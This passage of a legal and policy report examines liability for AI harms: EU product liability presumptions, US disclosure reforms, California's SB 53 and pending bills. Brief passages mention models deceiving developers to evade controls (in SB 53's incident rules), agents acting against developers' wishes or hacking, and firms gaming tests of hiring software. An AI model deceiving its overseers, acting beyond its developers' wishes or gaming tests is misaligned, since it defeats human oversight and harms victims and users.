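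Trout would keep the government's backing but charge developers for it. He points out that nuclear operators paid the government a fee based on a plant's maximum power output, so they couldn't reduce the fee by running the plant more carefully. Under his plan, any developer training a model above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk of a disaster.

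To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including people at the companies. It would reward them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which they give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Answers that are more common than people predicted earn more. For example, if respondents expect 20 percent of the group to choose "more than 1 in 1,000" and 30 percent do, everyone who chose it receives a bonus. In theory, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do so. Developers would still be tempted to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own estimates when setting its fee.

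The money could then pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to projects they found useful, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. This addresses Weil's concern that companies underfund research their rivals can copy.

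Charging before training has a large advantage over damages, because the developer pays even if no accident gives a warning or the danger arises before release. But nobody can check the experts' estimates against a record of past disasters, and the survey method can't correct a mistake that most experts share. Trout also acknowledges that a government can't compensate anyone after human extinction. For that risk, his fee would work as a tax on danger rather than insurance.

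### What insurers and investors are hearing

Insurers have been moving to limit their coverage of AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

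These insurance exclusions mainly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, and they could either improve or reduce safety. A company that has to pay its own damages has more reason to be careful if it can afford them. If it can't, its victims lose compensation, and no insurer checks its precautions. Businesses without insurance may also ask the AI developer to promise to cover their losses.

Anthropic has made some promises of this kind without any upper limit, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. It disclosed them in its October 26 prospectus. Sellers also reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company had received an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission.

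Nolan counted about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's prospectus, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

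The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, its largest known legal bill, the copyright settlement, equals about eight days' revenue. Mowshowitz also reported that the company had committed to pay roughly $800 billion for computing power. If a disaster bankrupted it, the victims would probably have to share the company's remaining assets with the suppliers of that computing power.

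Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders can sue if they weren't told about an important one. The length of Anthropic's list is therefore poor evidence of how much it worries about lawsuits. But victims could quote the warnings to show that the company had foreseen the danger.

### Why developers paused training in 2026

If liability restrained frontier developers, its effect might appear in their most expensive safety decisions. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026. That same year, dozens of people sued the company, and Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop it from developing models.

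The timing alone doesn't show that fear of paying damages led to the pauses. The order Florida requested would have halted the work directly, whereas liability only makes the work more expensive.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Ortutay reports that he said no specific incident had prompted the decision, and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He also called for mandatory testing and for blocking models whose safety measures haven't kept up with their capabilities. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless its rivals did too.

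A company has little reason to admit publicly that it fears lawsuits, so its silence doesn't show that it is unconcerned. The cost of the delay is better evidence. Six weeks of revenue at the third-quarter pace is about $8 billion. If the delay cost Anthropic a tenth of that, and the company could pay $500 billion in damages, the delay would save it money only if it lowered the chance of a ruinous judgment by more than about 1 in 600. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, so he might well believe that six weeks of safety work could lower the risk of disaster that much. But if AI destroyed humanity, Anthropic would never have to pay damages, so liability can't explain why he would want to prevent it.

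## What do Europe's rules on disclosure and presumptions change?

Legislators can strengthen liability without raising damages, by giving injured people better access to evidence and by changing who has to prove what. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), does both for people injured by defective products. It replaces a directive from 1985, and each member state has to write it into national law by 9 December 2026.

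The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to apply to older ones. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither directive, so the EU corrected it in May 2026.

### Who can claim, and for what

Liability is strict, as it was under the old directive. The main change in scope is that software now counts as a product. According to the directive's preamble, this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. The directive excludes only free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

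OpenAI and the families suing it in California are still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product. A European family would probably win that argument but might lose a related one, because the preamble also says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice ruled against an Austrian woman who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are information too, so European claimants have the same reason as American ones to blame the chatbot's design rather than its words.

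The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Victims can also recover resulting financial losses, such as lost wages. Only individuals have these rights, but their heirs, insurers that have paid them, and organisations acting for them can also bring claims.

Carol Denby, the rejected payroll clerk, would get nothing because her loss is purely economic, meaning it doesn't result from injury or from damage to property or data. The preamble states that pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't create liability on their own. In Europe she would have to rely on discrimination law, which shifts the burden of proof in a different way, and on her right to see her own data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the same limit applies to AI agents.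 A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable if the agent injures a customer, but not if it loses the customer's money.

Claimants can sue the manufacturer or the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can also sue the company that imported the product or the manufacturer's official representative, so they don't have to collect damages in California or Shenzhen. But a hospital or employer that merely uses an AI system is usually not liable under the directive.

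### When courts order disclosure and presume a defect

Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order can cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court has to consider trade secrets and other people's interests. The court can restrict who sees a secret, but secrecy isn't an automatic reason to refuse disclosure. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a company may therefore have to compile and organise its records, not just hand over existing documents. Defendants can ask for evidence from claimants too.

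Article 10 starts with the old rule that the claimant must prove a defect, her damage and the link between them. It then adds presumptions, which the defendant can rebut. A court must presume that the product was defective if

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or
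- she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

The last presumption matters most for AI. If a claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" in proving her case after disclosure, for instance because the technology is too complex, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that she shows is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and says that a claimant can show she faces these difficulties without explaining how the AI system works.

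### A faulty insulin pump under both rules

Suppose Jana Vogel, who lives in Munich and has diabetes, uses an insulin pump whose machine-learning software sets her doses. One night it gives her three times her usual amount. She passes out on the stairs, breaks her hip and loses €60,000, mostly in wages. The pump's screen shows how much insulin she received but not why. The manufacturer suggests that she entered an upcoming meal and then fell asleep without eating.

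If the pump reached the market in November 2026, the old rules apply. Vogel can prove her damage with hospital records, but to prove a defect she needs the pump's sensor readings, the software version and the company's test results. The 1985 directive has no disclosure rules, so she depends on Germany's narrower procedure and has to know which documents to ask for. If the company ignores a court order to produce them, the judge may hold that against it but doesn't have to. Even if she gets the records, the experts may be unable to explain the dose. If the judge then thinks it is 65 percent likely that the software was faulty, Vogel loses, because a German judge must normally be convinced that there was a defect, not just find it likely.

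If the pump reached the market in January 2027, the case goes differently.

1. Vogel makes her claim plausible with the hospital's blood tests and the dose history on the screen.
2. She asks the court to order disclosure of the logs, the test results and complaints from other users. The company objects that its dosing method is secret. The judge lets only the lawyers and an expert see that part.
3. If the company withholds the logs, the judge presumes that the pump was defective. The same happens if the logs show that it broke a safety rule on maximum doses. The dose alone probably isn't an obvious malfunction, because a large meal could justify it. Emptying the whole cartridge would be.
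4. If she establishes a defect that makes the pump give too much insulin, the judge presumes that it caused her collapse, since overdoses typically do that.
5. If the company discloses everything and the experts still can't explain the dose, the judge can find that proving a defect is excessively difficult. At 65 percent a defect is likely, so the judge must presume it.
6. The company can still win by rebutting the presumption. Its logs might show that Vogel entered a meal of 90 grams of carbohydrate at 11 p.m.

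The fifth step helps her more in Germany than it would in Ireland, where judges ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. An Irish claimant whose claim was 65 percent likely to be true would have won under the old rules too. The directive doesn't define "likely", so the Court of Justice may eventually have to.

The company would still have some defences. It isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. A developer might well argue this about a learned model whose failures surprised the whole field. Germany keeps this defence for most products, while Finland excludes it. But the company can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if it came from an update that the company controlled or from a missing safety update. It also can't limit its liability in the terms of service,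 as Character.AI allegedly tried to do with its $100 cap.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

By late summer 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed the necessary laws. Reed Smith counted twelve more countries with draft laws and seven that had taken only first steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that the German parliament passed the law on 8 October and that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria still had only a ministry draft five days before the deadline.

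When a country is late putting the directive into national law, claimants there have a problem, because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If Vogel lived in Madrid and Spain had no new law, a Spanish judge would have to read existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but couldn't create a presumption that contradicts existing law. Vogel might then have to sue the Spanish state for missing the deadline.

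The national laws also differ, although the directive mostly forbids stricter or weaker rules. Finland and Sweden have proposed softer wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to get. The Belgian government has acknowledged that the disclosure rule goes further than Belgium's present law. In Germany, the disclosure rules worried businesses. In *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), its statement on the bill, the national chamber of industry and commerce (DIHK) called for procedural fairness to be preserved.

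### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, intended the product rules to work alongside an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, such as negligence. It proposed both in September 2022. Under national law, people can bring fault-based claims against defendants, and for losses, that the product rules don't cover. The Commission gave the example of someone whom an AI recruitment system had discriminated against.

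Article 3 of the proposal covered evidence about high-risk AI systems, which include most hiring software. A person with a plausible claim could first ask the company for evidence and, if it refused, ask a court to order disclosure before suing. If the company disobeyed the order, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care. By contrast, Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive lets people seek disclosure only after they have sued, unless national law lets them ask sooner.

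Under Article 4, if the claimant proved that the defendant was at fault, and that fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court would presume that it had. The claimant would still have to prove that the output caused her loss. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

Suppose Denby had applied for a job in Vienna through software whose developer had never checked its training data for age bias, although the law required the check. She would have had to prove that the developer skipped it. The court could then have presumed that this failure lowered her score, but she would also have had to show that the employer rejected her because of the score.

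BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected in 2022 that people harmed by AI would still have to prove fault, which it thought practically impossible with opaque systems. The criticism is mostly right. Unless the company had disobeyed a disclosure order, Article 4 would have helped with causation only after the claimant had proved fault, which is the hardest part. So the proposal would have helped claimants more against a company that hid its records than against one that disclosed everything about a system nobody could explain. The Product Liability Directive handles unexplainable systems better, because it doesn't require fault and has a presumption for technically complex cases. But BEUC gave too little credit to Article 3, which could have helped people find out whether anyone was at fault.

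The legal scholar Philipp Hacker also thought the two proposals were half-hearted. In a 2024 study for the European Parliament, he recommended extending the AI Liability Directive to general-purpose AI, adding some strict liability, and turning it into a software regulation, which would apply directly in every EU country.

Other critics wanted no directive at all. Associations of technology companies and insurers argued that the AI Act, the EU's main safety rules for AI, and the new product rules already covered the important risks, and that another law would add cost and uncertainty. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who drafted an opinion for the Parliament's internal market committee, called the proposal premature and unnecessary. On this view, legislators should have waited to see how the other two laws worked.

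Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in Parliament, defended it by arguing that without common rules companies would face 27 different liability systems, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones. He said uncertainty would also favour the large companies that develop AI over the people and businesses that use it.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Voss blamed lobbying by the technology industry and warned of a "Wild West". The announcement came as the US government was attacking European technology rules, but the Commission denied giving in to pressure and said the decision was part of its effort to simplify EU law. *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk et al., 2026) reports that the withdrawal became formal on 6 October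 2025 and that EU law still has no general liability system for AI.

Voss's prediction about fragmentation seems correct so far. LeMagIT's *Devant le juge, qui est responsable des erreurs de l'IA ?* describes national courts deciding case by case how to divide responsibility between the designers and users of AI systems. But Voss's own proposal would have left much of the variation between countries in place, because each would have kept its own definition of fault.

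### Could judges fill the gap?

Courts may be able to reach some of the same results without the withdrawn directive. Under the EU principle of effectiveness, national procedural rules must not make it practically impossible or excessively difficult to exercise a right under EU law. The Court of Justice relied on this principle in the Danfoss case on opaque pay systems.

The court used similar reasoning about product liability in 2017. A Frenchman had developed multiple sclerosis soon after hepatitis B vaccinations, and medical research had neither established nor ruled out a connection. The court said that a judge could still infer a defect and a causal link from facts such as the short interval and the lack of any family history of the disease, because requiring proof from medical research would make it too difficult to use the rights in the directive. But it didn't allow a fixed rule that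 such facts always prove the case, so claimants can't count on a presumption.

The argument also works only for rights that come from EU law. If Vogel sued her hospital for failing to monitor the pump, her claim would rest on German negligence law, so the principle would normally not apply. She could try to connect the claim to EU law by arguing that the hospital had broken the AI Act. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that EU rules on vehicle approval protect individual car buyers, and that buyers must be able to get compensation if their cars contain illegal devices that weaken emission controls. Whether the AI Act protects individuals in the same way is an open question.

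Even if the argument is right, someone has to take a case far enough for a judge to consider it, and the people who would have to do that rarely sue. A statute, by contrast, would have helped claimants from the day it took effect.

### What the directive does for each barrier

The directive's largest changes concern evidence and proof. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes the manufacturer's greater knowledge of its product as a long-standing obstacle to claims. The new rules reduce that advantage, because a company that withholds its records now risks losing the case. They also offer a way out of the "Catch-22" that Cen and colleagues described, since a claimant needs only a plausible case to get access to them. A strict judge could still recreate the problem by demanding details that only the company has.

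The disclosure duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that never tested its product has no test results to disclose and may avoid the presumption. But the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Once that requirement applies, a missing log might count as a breach of a safety rule, which is a separate ground for the presumption.

The directive does little to help people find out that AI was involved in an injury, because it doesn't require companies to tell anyone. But it does give people time to sue, since the three-year limit starts only when the victim knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Denby's American deadline ran from each rejection, regardless of what she knew. Under the directive, the right to compensation usually ends after ten years, or after 25 if the injury took a long time to appear.

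The presumptions affect the finances of suing indirectly, by raising the chance of winning. Suppose Vogel would have to pay €25,000 in costs if she lost, and nothing if she won. With a 30 percent chance of winning €60,000, she can expect to gain only €500 by suing. If the presumptions raise her chance to 60 percent, the expected gain is €26,000. But for someone with a €2,000 injury who risks €10,000 in costs, suing at 60 percent still means an expected loss of €2,800. The directive removes the old €500 deduction for property damage, which helps with small claims, but it doesn't change who pays the lawyers. Consumer organisations can bring some of these claims for a group under a separate EU law, but which cases they take to court depends on their budgets.

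The directive also doesn't ensure that a company can pay for a disaster. It doesn't require manufacturers to buy insurance. Countries may set up funds for victims of insolvent manufacturers, preferably without public money, but they don't have to.

The new rules have no record of results yet, because no court can have decided a case about a product they cover. The law firm Reed Smith is advising manufacturers to locate their testing and safety records and decide who is responsible for security updates. If they do, some products may become safer before anyone sues. The firm also recommends that manufacturers review how long they keep documents and protect legal analysis from disclosure, which could leave claimants with fewer documents to obtain.

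The Commission must publish final judgments from national appeal courts and supreme courts in a free database, so researchers will be able to follow the appeals. The database won't include settlements or cases that end in a lower court. The Commission's first evaluation is due by 9 December 2030.

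## Which procedural reforms would strengthen the incentive for frontier developers?

The European Union has eased the burden of proof, but its rules mainly help people who already suspect a product harmed them and can pay a lawyer. American reformers have focused on earlier obstacles, such as discovering the harm, and on the cost of suing. They usually have people like Carol Denby in mind, and much of what would help her would make little difference to a frontier developer.

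### Testers and reports on groups

Kim and Eisler want testers to be able to sue over biased software. A tester applies for a flat or a job without wanting it, to find out whether the landlord or employer discriminates. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that the Fair Housing Act gave a Black tester a right to truthful information, so she could sue a property company that had falsely told her it had no flats available. To test software, testers would submit invented applications that differ only in signs of race, sex or age.

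Matched applications give strong evidence even in small numbers. Suppose a tester sends 200 matched pairs to the program that advances 30 percent of younger applicants and 24 percent of equally qualified older ones. The program will advance only the younger applicant in about 12 pairs, and only the older one in none. If those differences came from randomness rather than age, the chance that all 12 would favour the younger applicant would be 1 in 2¹², or 1 in 4,096. Denby's statistician got weaker evidence from 1,000 real applicants in each group.

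Researchers already test language models this way. Kim and Eisler cite a study in which commercial models assessed about 361,000 résumés and showed consistent racial and gender disparities. They also cite a 2020 ruling that researchers don't break the federal computer-crime law merely by creating fictitious profiles in violation of a website's terms. Testing a vendor's product is harder, because the tester needs real vacancies and believable work histories, and usually sees only the employer's decision.

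Testers may also lack standing, because federal courts only hear cases from people who have suffered a concrete injury. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that people whose credit files wrongly linked them to terrorism couldn't sue for damages if the credit agency had never sent the files to anyone. A tester who didn't want the job could face a similar objection. A federal appeals court in Chicago let two employment testers sue in 2000, but Congress can't guarantee that right everywhere, because the standing requirement comes from the Constitution. Testers can still help without suing. If a non-profit published its test results, Denby could cite them in her complaint, which would help it survive a motion to dismiss.

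Kim and Eisler would also require employers, lenders and landlords to report how their algorithms' decisions differ between protected groups. They base this on the annual report in which larger American employers list their workers by job category, race and sex. A similar report on hiring software would show disparities that no single applicant can see. But the existing report leaves out age, and federal law stops the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from publishing individual employers' answers. Denby would benefit only if legislators added age and made the new reports public, or if an agency acted on them. Kim and Eisler also propose letting regulators demand aggregate results without the source code, but the EEOC can't use that power to help her if it has stopped pursuing disparate impact claims.

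### Access to the system

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test that judges could apply to disputed requests for evidence once a claimant has sued. The judge first asks whether the request is necessary. A request fails this part if the claimant could prove her case with the evidence she already has, or couldn't prove it even with everything the company has.

The judge then compares the request with a baseline, the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the elements of her claim. In a hiring case this might be the ability to run the program, the employer's settings and a sample of applications. The request passes if

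benefit of request ÷ risk of request ≥ benefit of baseline ÷ risk of baseline.

The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to create the same access herself. The risk is the company's potential loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose the baseline would cost Denby $2 million to replicate and has a 1 percent chance of exposing a secret worth $10 million. The risk is then $100,000, and the ratio of benefit to risk is 20.

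| Request (invented figures) | Benefit | Risk | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past scores and applicants' ages | $1.5 million | $50,000 | 30 | Passes |
| Source code | $3 million | $1 million | 3 | Fails |

Finally, the vendor can offer a substitute that serves Denby's purpose equally well and has at least as good a ratio. If it cares most about secrecy, it can withhold the evidence and let the jury assume that the evidence would have hurt its case.

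Judges could use this test now, since it only organises existing rules on relevance and proportionality. It would give them a reason to reject vague claims of secrecy. But the parties would argue over every number, and the cost of replicating a model isn't the same as its value as evidence. The first step could also defeat Denby's request if the vendor has deleted the version that scored her. She might then be unable to prove her case even with everything the vendor still has, so a judge who applied the test literally would refuse the request.

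Current law does little to prevent such deletions. A company generally has to preserve evidence only once it can foresee a lawsuit. If electronic records are lost, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Federal rules require private employers to keep hiring records for a year. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep these records, including data from automated decision systems, for four years. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. These duties don't clearly extend to keeping a working copy of an old model.

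In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart proposes letting people test a decision-making system before they sue. Someone who received an unfavourable decision would have 30 days to request a test version and could query it up to 50 times with changed inputs. The company would have to run the version that made the decision and keep logs for three years, and missing evidence would count against the company. In his example, a hiring program scores a 58-year-old woman at 0.42, below the cutoff of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71, and the employer has to justify the difference. A rise of more than 15 percentile points would also require a justification, even if it left her below the cutoff.

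This is an improvement on the experiment that exposed iTutorGroup. In the earlier example with a learned score, only about one in twelve rejected older applicants would get a different decision, but many more could see that the program had lowered their score. The results could still mislead them. A résumé with a 2011 degree and 35 years of experience looks inconsistent, and the program might react to the inconsistency rather than to age. If each harmless change had a 5 percent chance of causing a large random shift in the score, the chance of at least one such shift in 50 queries would be 92 percent. One of Stewart's criteria addresses this by requiring at least three changes that move the score in the same direction.

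A company could also recognise test queries and answer them more fairly than real applications, as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced checks.

### Making claims worth bringing

A lawyer who spends $80,000 worth of time on Denby's case, with a 30 percent chance of winning, needs about $267,000 from a win to break even on average. Congress could override the Supreme Court's 1992 decision and let judges award that much. It could also let winners under the age statute recover their experts' fees.

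Fixed damages would probably do more. Suppose a law gave $1,000 to every applicant whom an employer hadn't told that software would score them. If 15,000 people sued together with a 60 percent chance of winning, a lawyer taking a third of the award could expect $3 million. That equals the expected fee for the 15,000 bias claims in the earlier example, and the lawyer wouldn't need a statistician. But the employer could avoid the damages by notifying applicants, without making the scores less biased.

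Fixed damages work only if the law creates a private right of action, meaning that the people affected can sue under it. Recent state laws on AI often don't create one. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but only the attorney general could have enforced it. In May 2026, before it took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower law on notices, explanations and human review. The new law takes effect in January 2027 and also leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Connecticut's SB 5, which became law in 2026, does the same for its requirements on hiring notices. Its rule that employers can't use AI as a defence may matter more to applicants, because they can rely on it in ordinary discrimination suits.

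Congress could also limit arbitration. In 2022 it let people who allege sexual harassment or assault ignore arbitration clauses and class waivers they had accepted beforehand. A similar law for algorithmic harm would protect group claims. States can't do much themselves, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state laws that single out arbitration.

### What a frontier developer's victims need

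If a frontier model helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital will know without a tester that something went wrong, and its losses may be large enough to attract a good lawyer. It is much less likely to know which model the attackers used, what the developer's tests had shown, and whether anyone inside the company had objected to the release. Reforms to disclosure and record-keeping would therefore help the hospital more than reports on groups or fixed damages of $1,000.

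California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to create some of the relevant records. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, which include publishing a safety framework and complying with it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

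California requires frontier developers to report some incidents even if nobody is hurt. For example, they must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it defines these by the harm they lead to. California's rule is therefore better at revealing near misses, where nobody is harmed and so nobody sues.

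Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and they are capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The records could matter more if they helped injured people win damages.

### Can these records prove negligence?

A jury can see from a company's published framework which precautions the company considered sensible. Courts often admit a company's own safety rules as evidence of reasonable care, although breaking one doesn't automatically make the company negligent.

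SB 53 may make a broken promise more serious, because it requires large developers to follow their frameworks. California courts presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and thereby causes someone the law was meant to protect the kind of injury it was meant to prevent. Suppose a developer promised to test each model's ability to write computer worms, skipped the test, and released the model that disabled the hospital. The hospital could make the plausible but untested argument that the developer broke SB 53 and should have to prove that it acted reasonably. The hospital would still have to persuade the court that SB 53 protects individual victims, and that the test would probably have changed the decision to release the model.

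Incident reports could prove that a developer already knew about a danger. If the developer had told California in March that a model had written a working computer worm, it could hardly call a similar attack on a hospital in June unforeseeable. But the hospital can't get that report through a public records request, because SB 53 exempts such reports from disclosure. From 2027 the state will publish only anonymised summaries. Federal freedom-of-information law also protects confidential business information, so having developers report to a federal agency instead probably wouldn't help.

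Even if a report is exempt from public records requests, a claimant can usually ask the developer for its copy during discovery. But the hospital would first have to identify the right developer and survive a motion to dismiss without the report. Legislators could also keep such reports out of lawsuits. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, and a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure will keep companies' reports out of both discovery and trials. Both laws aim to encourage candour, and claimants can still seek the underlying logs and question witnesses. That seems a reasonable compromise for frontier AI if developers also have to keep the logs.

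Whistleblowers might reveal what reports leave out. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't clearly protect those who give documents to journalists or victims' lawyers, so claimants may get the information only after an official investigation. Connecticut's SB 5 also protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. Courts usually admit a company's internal messages as evidence against it, unless they are confidential communications with its lawyers.

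The tobacco industry shows how much such documents can matter. In 1994, journalists and Congress received papers that a paralegal had secretly copied from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. In one, from 1963, the company's lawyer called nicotine addictive. Smokers had been losing lawsuits for decades, but four years after the leak the industry agreed to pay American states more than $200 billion. The states had also found a new legal theory, so the documents only partly explain the settlement.

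Better evidence can raise the enforcement rate to 100 percent at most, which still leaves most of the harm unpaid when the loss far exceeds what the developer can pay. The developer in the earlier example can pay at most $500 billion towards a $10 trillion loss. If victims would win only a fifth of the time, it expects to pay 1 percent of the harm, and perfect evidence would raise this only to 5 percent. For a $2 billion computer worm, perfect evidence would raise the expected payment from a fifth of the harm to all of it. Better procedure can therefore make developers much more careful about disasters they can pay for, but larger ones require something else, such as compulsory insurance or punitive damages for near misses.

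### Would developers write less down?

The most serious objection to these reforms is that developers will create fewer records if claimants can use them. Google's conduct provides some evidence for this. In 2008, while facing antitrust scrutiny, it told employees to be careful about what they wrote and set internal chats to disappear by default. Years later, it still allowed employees' chats to be deleted automatically during lawsuits. In 2023, Google lost a case brought by the games company Epic after the judge told jurors they could assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google's defense.

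An AI developer that copied Google might lose safety information as well as embarrassing remarks. If its engineers didn't record a model's strange behaviour, the next team might not recognise the same problem. If it avoided a test because the result could appear in court, it might release a dangerous model without knowing it.

Developers have to keep some records, since they need test results and training logs to build better models. If a developer repairs a model after an injury, American courts generally don't let a claimant use the repair to prove that the model was defective or the developer negligent. But this rule doesn't cover a memo written before the injury that describes the danger, and a developer worried about lawsuits is most likely to avoid creating that kind of record.

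A presumption against companies with missing records could reverse the incentive to avoid testing. Suppose a developer expects to lose 60 percent of suits if its files contain a damaging test result, and 20 percent if it never ran the test. It is safer in court if it doesn't test. If judges presumed that a missing test would have shown the danger, and the developer then lost 70 percent of suits without one, it would do better to test. The presumption works only for tests that a law or an accepted standard requires. Courts can't infer much from a missing test for a danger that nobody had thought of, so a narrow privilege for voluntary incident reports may still be useful.

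### Weak suits and small companies

Easier access to evidence can also make weak claims profitable. Suppose a claimant has a 5 percent chance of winning $10 million, and discovery and trial would cost the developer $3 million. The claim is worth $500,000 on average, but the developer saves money by settling for anything under $3.5 million. Settlements like this do little to improve safety, because careful developers pay them too.

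Judges can already limit the cost by ordering a sample first. Early access might also prevent some suits. An applicant who queried a hiring program 50 times and found no sign of age bias would have less reason to hire a lawyer, and the lawyer less reason to take her case. Making losers pay the winner's costs would discourage weak suits too, but it would also deter people like Denby.

These costs would be hardest on small companies. A $3 million legal bill that is trivial for OpenAI could close a start-up. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for large developers. A law on hiring software could similarly exempt small vendors from reports on groups.

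Size limits make more sense for paperwork than for liability, because exempting small developers from damages would be more dangerous. A start-up with few assets already has less reason to be careful than a rich developer, and if its model is capable enough to cause a disaster, the harm to victims would be just as great.

### Bills that would extend liability

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt existing American law covers AI agents that act against their developers' wishes. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who should pay. Several bills would fill part of this gap in the law.

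The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. People could sue over defective designs, missing warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects present at deployment, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's summary of the bill, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill would largely settle whether ChatGPT is a product. It would help a family in court more than it would help Denby, whose complaint concerns discrimination. The bill has not become law and will lapse on January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends.

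In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan published a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties are those, such as a hospital, that never used the model or agreed to its terms. On the same day the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

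Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a narrower bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable under civil and criminal law for hacking by those agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Criminal liability could partly make up for a developer's inability to pay damages, because an executive who doesn't fear a bankrupt company's debts may still fear prison, provided the offence covers individuals and prosecutors can prove it. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

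### Shields, safe harbours and preemption

Other proposals would reduce liability. A liability shield blocks certain claims, and a safe harbour protects a company that meets set conditions. Under preemption, federal law overrides state law, which could remove claims, disclosure duties, or both.

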